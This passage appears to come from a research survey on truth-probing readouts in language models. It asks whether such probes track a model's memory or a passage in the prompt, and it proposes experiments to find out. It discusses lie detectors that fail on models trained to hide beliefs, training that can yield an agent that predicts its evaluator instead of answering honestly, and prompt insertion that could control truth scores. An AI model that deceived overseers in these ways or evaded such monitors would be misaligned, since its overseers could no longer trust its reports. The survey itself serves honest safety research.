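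But a picture the model never saw differs from a fact it has learned weakly. Schouten and colleagues also fitted a separate readout to each dataset, whereas a popularity split applies one readout to both popular and obscure facts. The prompts differ in format, and the science questions often have several premises. The SNLI hypotheses also contain clues to their own labels. The label-free readout fitted without premises reached 63% accuracy on them while barely responding to the picture descriptions.

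The pictures also show that the "true" end of a readout can be chosen wrongly. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a readout fitted without descriptions averaged 0.59 for supported hypotheses and 0.40 for contradicted ones at layer 16. At layer 20 the averages were 0.28 and 0.71, and it was right only 12% of the time. Without a description, the method has hardly any truth to find, so the end labelled "true" may be the wrong one once a description is added.

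### Moving a premise along the direction

To test whether these directions affect how a model uses a premise, Schouten and colleagues changed the model's activations. In layers 8 to 14 of the 13-billion-parameter model, they took the activations at the tokens that marked an affirmed premise as correct and shifted them towards the "false" end of the direction, without changing the prompt's wording. They then scored the hypothesis along the same direction.

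Scores for supported answers fell and scores for contradicted answers rose, as expected if the model now treats the premise as less likely to be true. The largest change was about 10 percentage points. The effect was larger for contrast-consistent reflection than for logistic regression, although logistic regression is usually the more accurate readout. By comparison, rewriting the premise as "incorrect" lowered the label-free score for right answers from 0.85 to 0.59 in the same model. The direction seems to carry some, but probably not all, of the information that links a premise to a conclusion.

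This makes it less likely that the readout only detects a surface feature such as a repeated name. But it does not separate the effects of memory and context, because both could affect a premise's position along the direction.

### Faithfulness to a supplied text

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tests whether probes trained on general facts also detect whether an answer is faithful to a text in the prompt. It trained probes on simple labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, then applied them to Llama 3.1 8B on three new tasks. In two of them, the model answered questions about a passage, and in the third it read a news article followed by a true or false summary. The probes generally did better than chance on all three, although none of the training statements came with a text.

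The paper concludes that the probes generalise from factual truth to truth grounded in context. The question-answering results are weak evidence for this, because the passages are normally accurate and a readout of memory would often give the same answer. News summaries are a better test, since the model is less likely to have memorised an article's details, but the true and false summaries come from different collections, so a probe might partly separate them by style. None of the passages was written to contradict the model's memory.

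In another experiment, the prompt contained five worked examples from MMLU, a set of exam questions. Making three of them wrong hardly changed how well the probes judged the final answer, so false statements elsewhere in a prompt do not always disturb a readout. Ravfogel and colleagues found that false sentences had a large effect, but they measured the probability of the model's next word and used sentences that all concerned the same relation.

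### Conversations that reverse the scores

Longer conversations can change a readout much more. In a January 2026 study, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B using general yes-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The first version reversed when the prompt announced an "opposite day" and gave a few inverted answers. They then added opposite-day prompts to the fitting data so that the readout wouldn't simply track the expected reply.

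They then replayed conversations in which the model had supposedly taken part. In one it discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. At several points they asked new questions and computed a margin, which, like *D*, is a difference: the score of the factual answer minus that of the non-factual one. The margin went from positive to negative for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly stable for general questions.

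The model's answers changed in much the same way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to zero on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. Within the same conversation, a single direction thus gave factual answers the higher score on general questions and the lower score on chakra questions.

The conversation contradicted only one of the two sets of facts, so the apparent split between them may not be due to popularity. Scores for general facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, may have stayed stable because the facts are well known or because nobody in the conversation disputed them. When the opposite-day prompt did challenge general facts, the model answered only 11.8% of those questions correctly, so being well known was not enough to prevent errors.

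How the text presents a claim also matters. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores moved back and forth with the side the model was arguing. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the readout tracks the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in its knowledge. On that view, a reference document in the prompt might move scores less than a conversation in which the model has endorsed the claim.

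### Contrast-consistent search after a conversation

In an appendix, Lampinen and colleagues tried contrast-consistent search on the same material. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs whose directions classified general questions with at least 90% accuracy in an empty prompt. After a conversation, those directions often did worse than chance on questions about its topic. Many also did worse than chance on the general questions, which the model still answered correctly 95% of the time.

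This is one of the few results for a label-free readout in a prompt that contradicts some of what the model has learned, and it doesn't match the hypothesis well. If a fact's popularity determined whether the readout follows memory or context, the readout should keep following memory for well-known facts. Here it often failed on well-known facts even though the conversation was about something else. A fading memory signal would only bring scores down to about 50%, so scores well below that suggest that some directions reversed.

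Results vary between runs, and a direction that works in an empty prompt may partly rely on features unrelated to truth. Still, accuracy on common knowledge in a short prompt is evidently a poor predictor of how contrast-consistent search will behave later in a conversation.

### Knowledge that models do not state

A readout can also disagree with a model's answers in a useful way. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much more a model's activations reveal about an answer than its output probabilities do. They asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not appeared. They define knowledge of a fact as

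*K* = (right–wrong pairs ranked correctly) / (all right–wrong pairs),

where a pair counts as correct if the right answer has the higher score. The definition works for any score, so it allows a fair comparison between a linear probe and several scores based on output probabilities.

The labelled probe beat the best of those scores in every combination of model and relation. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples, but the probe still ranked both it and "Volvo" above all the wrong answers.

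For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced the correct answer. The probe was probably not just tracking what the model tends to say. The correct answers in its training data were the model's most likely replies, so that shortcut would have lowered the score of an answer the model never gives.

If a passage leaves this hidden knowledge intact, a readout might still favour Ngerulmud when the model answers "Apia". That would count against a popularity split, at least for a labelled probe. But Gekhman and colleagues used no passages and reported results by relation, not popularity. Their probe was also trained on labels to detect correctness, and a label-free method might pick up a different feature of the same activations.

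*Probing the Geometry of Truth* has a smaller example of disagreement between a readout and a model's answers. Its probe accepted about 80% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to trivia questions, and 64% of those were right. The model's overall accuracy was 55%, so about 80% of the answers the probe rejected were wrong.

### Probe scores and training exposure

Ye and colleagues also tried labelled probes on their questions about frequent entities and entities that appeared exactly once in OLMo 2's training data, again without passages. One was a small neural network that scored each of four options and chose the one with the highest score. The other was a linear probe, for which they report the average score of the correct answers.

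| | Frequent, 7B | Seen once, 7B | Frequent, 32B | Seen once, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, accuracy | 86.5% | 53.6% | 92.2% | 68.2% |
| Small-network probe, accuracy | 90.8% | 75.7% | 93.0% | 79.4% |
| Linear probe, average score of correct answers | 82.3% | 84.3% | 72.3% | 84.3% |

The 84.3% does not measure how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones, although the paper describes it as high separability and concludes that models encode rare facts they fail to express. A probe that gave 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would get the same result. The linear scores therefore do not show that the models encode rare facts as clearly as common ones.

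The small-network probe is more informative because it has to choose between options. Its accuracy is lower for rare entities, as expected if the memory signal fades, but it drops less than the accuracy of the model's answers. In the smaller model, the probe is more accurate than the answers by 4 points on frequent entities and 22 points on rare ones. This could mean that more of the model's knowledge of rare facts is missing from its answers but recoverable with a readout.

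But some of the advantage may come from the wording of the options. Ye and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on events that happened after its training, so it could not have memorised the answers. On one set of these questions the probe chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On another set it reached only 35%. If the questions about rare entities contain similar clues, the 75.7% overstates how much of those facts the probe recovered from memory.

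### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared a label-free readout's results across levels of fact popularity or model confidence when a passage contradicts the model's memory. One could exist under another name, since researchers call the subject knowledge conflict, latent knowledge, belief or truthfulness. The popularity split remains a hypothesis with no direct evidence for or against it.

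The closest studies of popularity, such as *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, examine what models write. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) draws a sharper contrast, comparing 100 questions about the most-viewed PopQA subjects with 100 about the least-viewed, each paired with a plausible false answer. It uses about 4,800 responses from eight models to study how they explain their choices when memory and context conflict. Tighidet and colleagues examined a model's internal activity when the prompt directly contradicted its memory, but they studied which neurons affect whether the model follows memory or context and did not score the rival answers for truth.

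The gap may have partly practical causes. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* queried all five of its models through online services, which return text but not the activations a probe needs. Researchers who study activations use models they can run themselves, but they usually choose questions the model is likely to answer correctly, which excludes most facts as obscure as Palau's capital.

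## How to test for a popularity split and what each result would mean

Researchers can test for a popularity split by combining existing techniques on one set of facts: closed-book filters, passages with substituted answers and label-free readouts. The model must have open weights, because the readouts use its activations. Open training text would also help, because counting a fact's mentions in it measures popularity better than page views do.

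### Facts and prompts

The researcher first asks each question several times in different words, with no passage, and keeps the facts the model usually gets right. The memory answer and the true answer are then always the same, so the results can't show whether a readout tracks truth.

To separate the effect of popularity from that of confidence, the set needs enough popular facts on which the model has low confidence and enough obscure facts on which it has high confidence. For example, many documents name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but a small model may still assign substantial probability to Sydney. Let *D* be the truth score of the memory answer minus that of the passage answer. If *D* changed with confidence among equally popular facts, but not with popularity among facts with equal model confidence, the split would depend on confidence, and popularity would only be a rough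 guide to it.

Confidence measurements are noisy, so when facts are sorted by confidence, a popular fact that looks uncertain is more likely than most to have a score that is too low by chance. The researcher should therefore measure confidence again with new wordings and use the second measurement in the analysis.

Each fact then appears in four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Text before the question |
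|---|---|
| No passage | None |
| Supporting | The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud. |
| Contradicting | The capital of Palau is Apia. |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Samoa is Apia. |

The irrelevant sentence is true and contains the rival name, Apia, so it shows whether a readout favours Apia merely because the name has appeared. A second irrelevant sentence that names neither town would show the effect of adding any text at all. That effect can be large. In tests by Schouten and colleagues, random letters moved some readouts about as far as real premises did.

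Two contrast pairs follow each prompt, one asking whether Ngerulmud is the capital and the other whether Apia is. Using both helps because the averages that a readout subtracts from the "Yes" and "No" texts are the same for both questions, so they cancel in *D* if *T* is the position along the direction, before conversion to a probability. The averages still affect which direction the method finds.

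### Fitting the readouts

The researcher fits each label-free method several times on a separate set of facts, changing only the share of prompts in which the passage contradicts memory. The shares could be 0%, 10%, 50% and 100%, for example. The balance of popular and obscure facts has to stay the same, because it can also change the fitted direction. The researcher then tests every fitted direction on the same items.

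Labelled items without passages, with popular and obscure ones pooled, determine which end of each direction counts as "true", and that choice then stays fixed. A direction that responds only to passages will be right about half the time on these items, so its sign will be arbitrary. The researcher should report that outcome rather than pick the end that looks better on the conflict items.

Researchers should also choose the layer using items without passages, or report results for every layer. Choosing it after seeing the results on conflicting passages would let them select for agreement with memory. Canavan and colleagues similarly used the layer where contrast-consistent search did best on their unmodified maths problems.

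### Controls

If most of the popular facts were about capitals and most of the obscure ones about film directors, a difference in *D* could come from the relation rather than from popularity. Each relation should therefore supply both popular and obscure facts, with the same type of answer. The substituted names should also be about equally famous, plausible and long in tokens across the two groups. Fame matters here because a famous substitute can make a passage more or less persuasive, depending on the experiment.

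Testing random directions shows how much of an effect the contrast pairs produce on their own. Canavan and colleagues draw a direction's weights uniformly from a sphere, so every direction is equally likely. A few hundred such draws, each with its sign fixed on the items without passages, would give a range of values of *D*. If the principal component's *D* on obscure conflicts falls inside that range, it is weak evidence that the component follows memory or context there.

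A supervised probe usually gives an upper bound for label-free methods, but this experiment needs two because "correct" can mean agreeing with either memory or the passage when they conflict. One probe is trained to predict agreement with memory and the other to predict agreement with the passage, on data where the two labels are unrelated. If even the memory probe can't recover the memory answer in conflicts about obscure facts, a linear label-free method has little chance of doing so at that layer.

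The model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" are an easier baseline to compute. Schouten and colleagues used a similar one, rescaling the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" to add up to 1. In Llama 2 7B, it was right on 80% of the science questions, compared with 63% for the label-free readout fitted without premises and 87% for the one fitted with them. Extracting activations is worth the effort only if the readout beats this baseline.

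### Weak memory or the passage

The decisive test is how often the readout favours the memory answer when memory and the passage conflict about an obscure fact. A rate near 50% would mean its memory signal is too weak to separate the two answers, while a rate far below 50% would mean it is following the passage.

Agreement slightly below 50% is harder to interpret. In the earlier illustration of a direction that mixes memory and passage, the readout favoured memory on 45% of obscure conflicts. An experiment would need about 780 facts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 45% from 50%, but only about 50 facts if the true figure were 30%. The supporting passages offer an easier test. The table uses the illustration's assumed signal strengths and noise, with one contrast pair per fact.

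| Readout | No passage | Supporting passage | Contradicting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Mixed direction | 58% | 69% | 45% |

The two readouts look the same without a passage. But with a mixed direction, agreement with memory differs by 24 points between supporting and contradicting passages. About 70 facts in each condition would usually be enough to detect this difference.

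A result of 50% can also occur when the readout strongly follows memory for half of the obscure facts and strongly follows the passage for the other half. The values of *D* would then form two clusters, whereas a weak signal would leave most of them near zero. Rewording the passages also helps distinguish these cases, because facts in two real clusters should mostly stay on the same side, while facts near zero should often change sides.

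### Mixed direction or single verdict

If the readout does follow the passage on obscure facts, the next task is to find out why. The table lists the main patterns.

| Memory favoured on obscure conflicts | Effect of changing the fitting mix | Match with the model's answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | Small | Weak | Memory signal fades |
| Well below 50% for some mixes only | Large | Partial | Direction mixes two signals |
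| Well below 50% for every mix | Small | Close | Model reaches a single verdict |
| Well above 50% for every mix | Small | Varies | Readout follows memory, so no split |

The readout should be compared with the model's answers item by item, because equal totals can come from different items. Suppose that on 100 obscure conflicts the model keeps its memory answer 40 times, and the readout also favours memory 40 times. These could be the same 40 facts, or the two could be unrelated, in which case they would still agree on about 52 of the 100 conflicts by chance. The comparison should also be made among facts the model holds with similar confidence, since a strong memory could affect the answer and the readout separately, without either reflecting a common verdict.

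A popularity split that is stable and matches the model's answers does not quite prove that the readout reflects a verdict on what is true, because a readout that only predicts the next word would produce the same split. Repeating the test with an instruction to answer only from the document should distinguish the two, since the instruction should change the predicted answer but not the verdict.

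The two supervised probes provide another check. Suppose the model follows the passage and answers "Apia". If the memory probe still favours Ngerulmud and the passage probe favours Apia, the activations contain separate information from both sources, and a fixed split may come from overlap between their directions. The model could still combine them into a verdict at a later layer, so this check works best when run at all layers.

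The cleanest test would use small networks trained on invented facts, as Kim and colleagues did, because any split would have to come from how often each fact appeared in training. The same split might not occur in a large model trained on ordinary text, so testing one would complement the small-network experiment.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a readout favours the memory answer on 95% of popular conflicts and 30% of obscure ones. If a share *w* of the test set is popular, the average is

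*A* = 0.95*w* + 0.30(1 − *w*).

The same readout scores 82% on a test set where 80% of the facts are popular, which makes it look fairly good but somewhat noisy, and 43% on a set where 20% are popular, which makes it look useless. It beats chance overall whenever more than 31% of the facts are popular, so most convenient test sets would make it look as if it followed memory.

Choosing whichever sign of the direction scores higher on the test makes this worse. Reversing the sign turns the 43% into 57%, but the readout now favours memory on 70% of obscure conflicts and 5% of popular ones. A researcher who saw only the 57% would not know that the readout favoured the context over Paris and nearly every other famous answer.

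Reporting results separately for each level of popularity and confidence avoids the problem, but the number of facts in each group limits how precise each result is. If a test set of 500 has 25 obscure facts, a true rate of 30% among them could easily be measured as anywhere from 12% to 48%.

### The split as an updated belief

If an experiment did find a split, people would still disagree about what the readout was reporting. The most favourable interpretation is that it reports what the model believes after reading the passage. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define honesty in a way that supports this. An agent that observes *o* gives an honest answer *y* if

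*P*(*y* | *o*) ≥ *P*(*y*′ | *o*)

for every other answer *y*′, where *P* comes from the agent's own model of the world. The honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess in the light of everything it can observe.

Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they make a mistake and the referee repeats it, the referee is honest but wrong, and nobody in the same position could have done better. Similarly, a readout that favours Apia after a false passage could be working perfectly and reporting the model's honest mistake.

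But this defence can excuse almost anything. If a referee wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes, ignores their correct report and gives the wrong decision, he is still honest by the definition. Likewise, whether a model trusts every passage or none, some set of beliefs would make its response honest. Wilder makes a similar point about language models in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, arguing that sufficiently bizarre beliefs can rationalise any behaviour, so describing a model in terms of beliefs is useful only against a standard of what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances.

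An experiment could supply such a standard by stating how reliable the passage is. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, suggest probing models with set-ups with known probabilities, such as an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones. Similarly, one prompt could describe the passage's source as right nine times in ten, and another could describe a source that tosses a coin to choose between the two names. The coin toss gives no evidence about which name is right, so a belief that responds to evidence should return to the memory answer. If the readout favours Apia as often with the coin-toss source as with the reliable one, it isn't measuring such a belief.

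### The split as the stronger signal

The other interpretation is that the readout picks up whichever source leaves the larger trace in the activations, without the model evaluating which source is right. This needs fewer assumptions, because a linear readout only has to add up the traces from recall and copying.

A fitting method could produce a mixed direction by combining a model's memory signal and passage signal into a score that the model itself never computes. The direction's split between France and Palau would then be evidence about the fitting method. Levinstein and Herrmann give the analogy of someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what an always-wrong uncle predicts. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares.

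Harding holds that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses it, and it can sometimes be wrong. The forecaster's predictions fail the second condition, use. To test for use in a split readout, a researcher would shift the activations along the readout's direction on conflicts about obscure facts, then check whether the model's answer changes from Apia to Ngerulmud and whether a shift of the same size in a random direction has less effect. Passing this test would show that the direction affects the model's answers, but not that it does so because it represents truth.

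The two interpretations may be more similar than they seem, because adding a memory signal to a passage signal can amount to updating a belief if the weights are right. They differ in whether the weights respond to evidence. Testing the effect of a second copy of the passage, or of a note that its source is unreliable, should therefore be more informative than testing many more ordinary conflicts between memory and context.

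### Whether "belief" is the right word

A more sceptical view is that "belief" misdescribes what these readouts find. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that a consistent readout need not track truth before Farquhar and colleagues proved it. One of their examples, a readout that scores "true and commonly believed", is especially relevant to popularity. Paris would get a high score as the capital of France, but few people have any belief about Palau's capital, so Ngerulmud and Apia would both get low scores. *D* would then be near zero, just as it would be if the memory signal faded for less popular facts. Questions with common misconceptions could distinguish the two explanations. If the model correctly answers "Canberra" where many people would choose Sydney, a readout of common belief should do worse than one of memory.

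In their experiments on LLaMA 30B, contrast-consistent search achieved a low loss on simple statements and their negations but was only 50% to 57% accurate. It had mostly learned to detect negation. In the last layer, its average score was 0.97 for the plain statements and 0.04 for the negated ones, although only about half of each were true. Probes trained on labelled data from other topics were right on at least 81% of plain scientific statements but only 37% to 41% of negated ones.

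These results come from three of the last layers of one 2023 model. Later work found that probes from the middle layers of other models handled negation much better, so the failure probably doesn't apply to language models in general. But the argument about consistency doesn't depend on the model.

Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. They say some critics confuse a goal with the means of reaching it when they argue that a system which only predicts the next word can't be tracking truth. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies, and a model may predict text better if it keeps track of what is true. They add that a model can base its reply on everything in the prompt and on what the prompt leaves out, so no wording can show what the model thinks independently of context. The prompt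 without a passage is a useful baseline, but there is no special reason to treat its result as the model's true belief about Palau.

Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four requirements that a belief-like representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A direction that represents the model's single verdict could do well on all four even if it followed memory for popular facts and context for obscure ones, because its score would reflect what the model concluded for every fact. A direction that mixes memory and context signals would do badly on uniformity, because its score would mostly reflect memory for facts about France and the passage for facts about Palau.

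Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four requirements to linear probes and were more optimistic. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering activations along the probe directions reliably changed their behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate. Training on diverse data gave directions that were consistent across domains. That answers some of the doubts about whether models have anything like beliefs, but it doesn't show that the directions are consistent across levels of popularity. A direction could work equally well for geography and chemistry but fail on obscure facts in both.

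### Validation on famous facts

People validate readouts on statements they can label with confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann give examples of claims this excludes, such as whether a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment. If readouts split by popularity, a high score on the famous facts that remain may be poor evidence of performance on obscure claims, which people are least able to check. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of this kind could go unnoticed because nobody has the labels needed to detect them.

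Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about training. Suppose developers reward an agent's answers using feedback that is perfect during training but would contain mistakes in some other situation. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform equally well, it may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's judgement rather than one that gives its own best guess. The two agents behave identically until the evaluator is wrong. Similarly, a readout that follows memory and one that follows the passage give the same results wherever memory and passage agree.

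The theorem concerns training that depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't cover readouts, which use activations. It also proves less than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that such training can't guarantee honesty, not that it will fail. The theorem wouldn't apply to a method that favoured honest agents for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues mention interpretability methods as a possible source of better feedback. But a readout can only provide better feedback if it stays reliable in cases where the evaluator is unreliable, and a popularity split would do the most harm in those cases.

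Research on lie detection suggests that the worry about validation is realistic. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors, two of them activation probes. When a prompt induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But the detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. A judge that read the models' written reasoning stayed fairly accurate, at 82%, though partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. These tests concerned lying rather than obscure facts, but they show that accuracy on a convenient test may not carry over to a harder one.

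Researchers could address part of the problem today by validating readouts on obscure facts that are easy to check. Wikidata contains a huge number of these, such as the capital of Palau, which few people know but anyone can look up. For claims that nobody can look up, the model's confidence would help, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the experiment found that a readout became unreliable below a certain level of confidence, users could disregard its scores for claims below that level. This would work only if the same pattern held for claims that nobody can look up.

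### When following the passage is desirable

When a passage contradicts its memory, an ideal reader would often still believe that Paris is the capital of France but give up the belief that Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau. A readout that splits in the same way may be using the better source each time, so its deference to the passage may not be a failure. Forcing it to follow memory would then make it less accurate.

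This argument is good when the passages come from a reliable collection and the purpose is to find the right answer, but much weaker when the readout is meant to check the passage or an answer based on it. Suppose 95% of passages about obscure facts are correct, and the readout always follows them. It would be 95% accurate on ordinary documents but wrong about every false passage. It would add no information beyond what is in the document, and an attacker who could insert a sentence into the prompt would also control the truth score.

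A user can get some protection by running the readout twice, with and without the passage. If "Apia is the capital of Palau" scores as true only when the passage is present, the score depends on the passage and can't serve as independent support for it. For an obscure claim, the score without the passage may also be close to a guess. In that case the readout can't help verify the passage, and the user has to check the passage's source instead.
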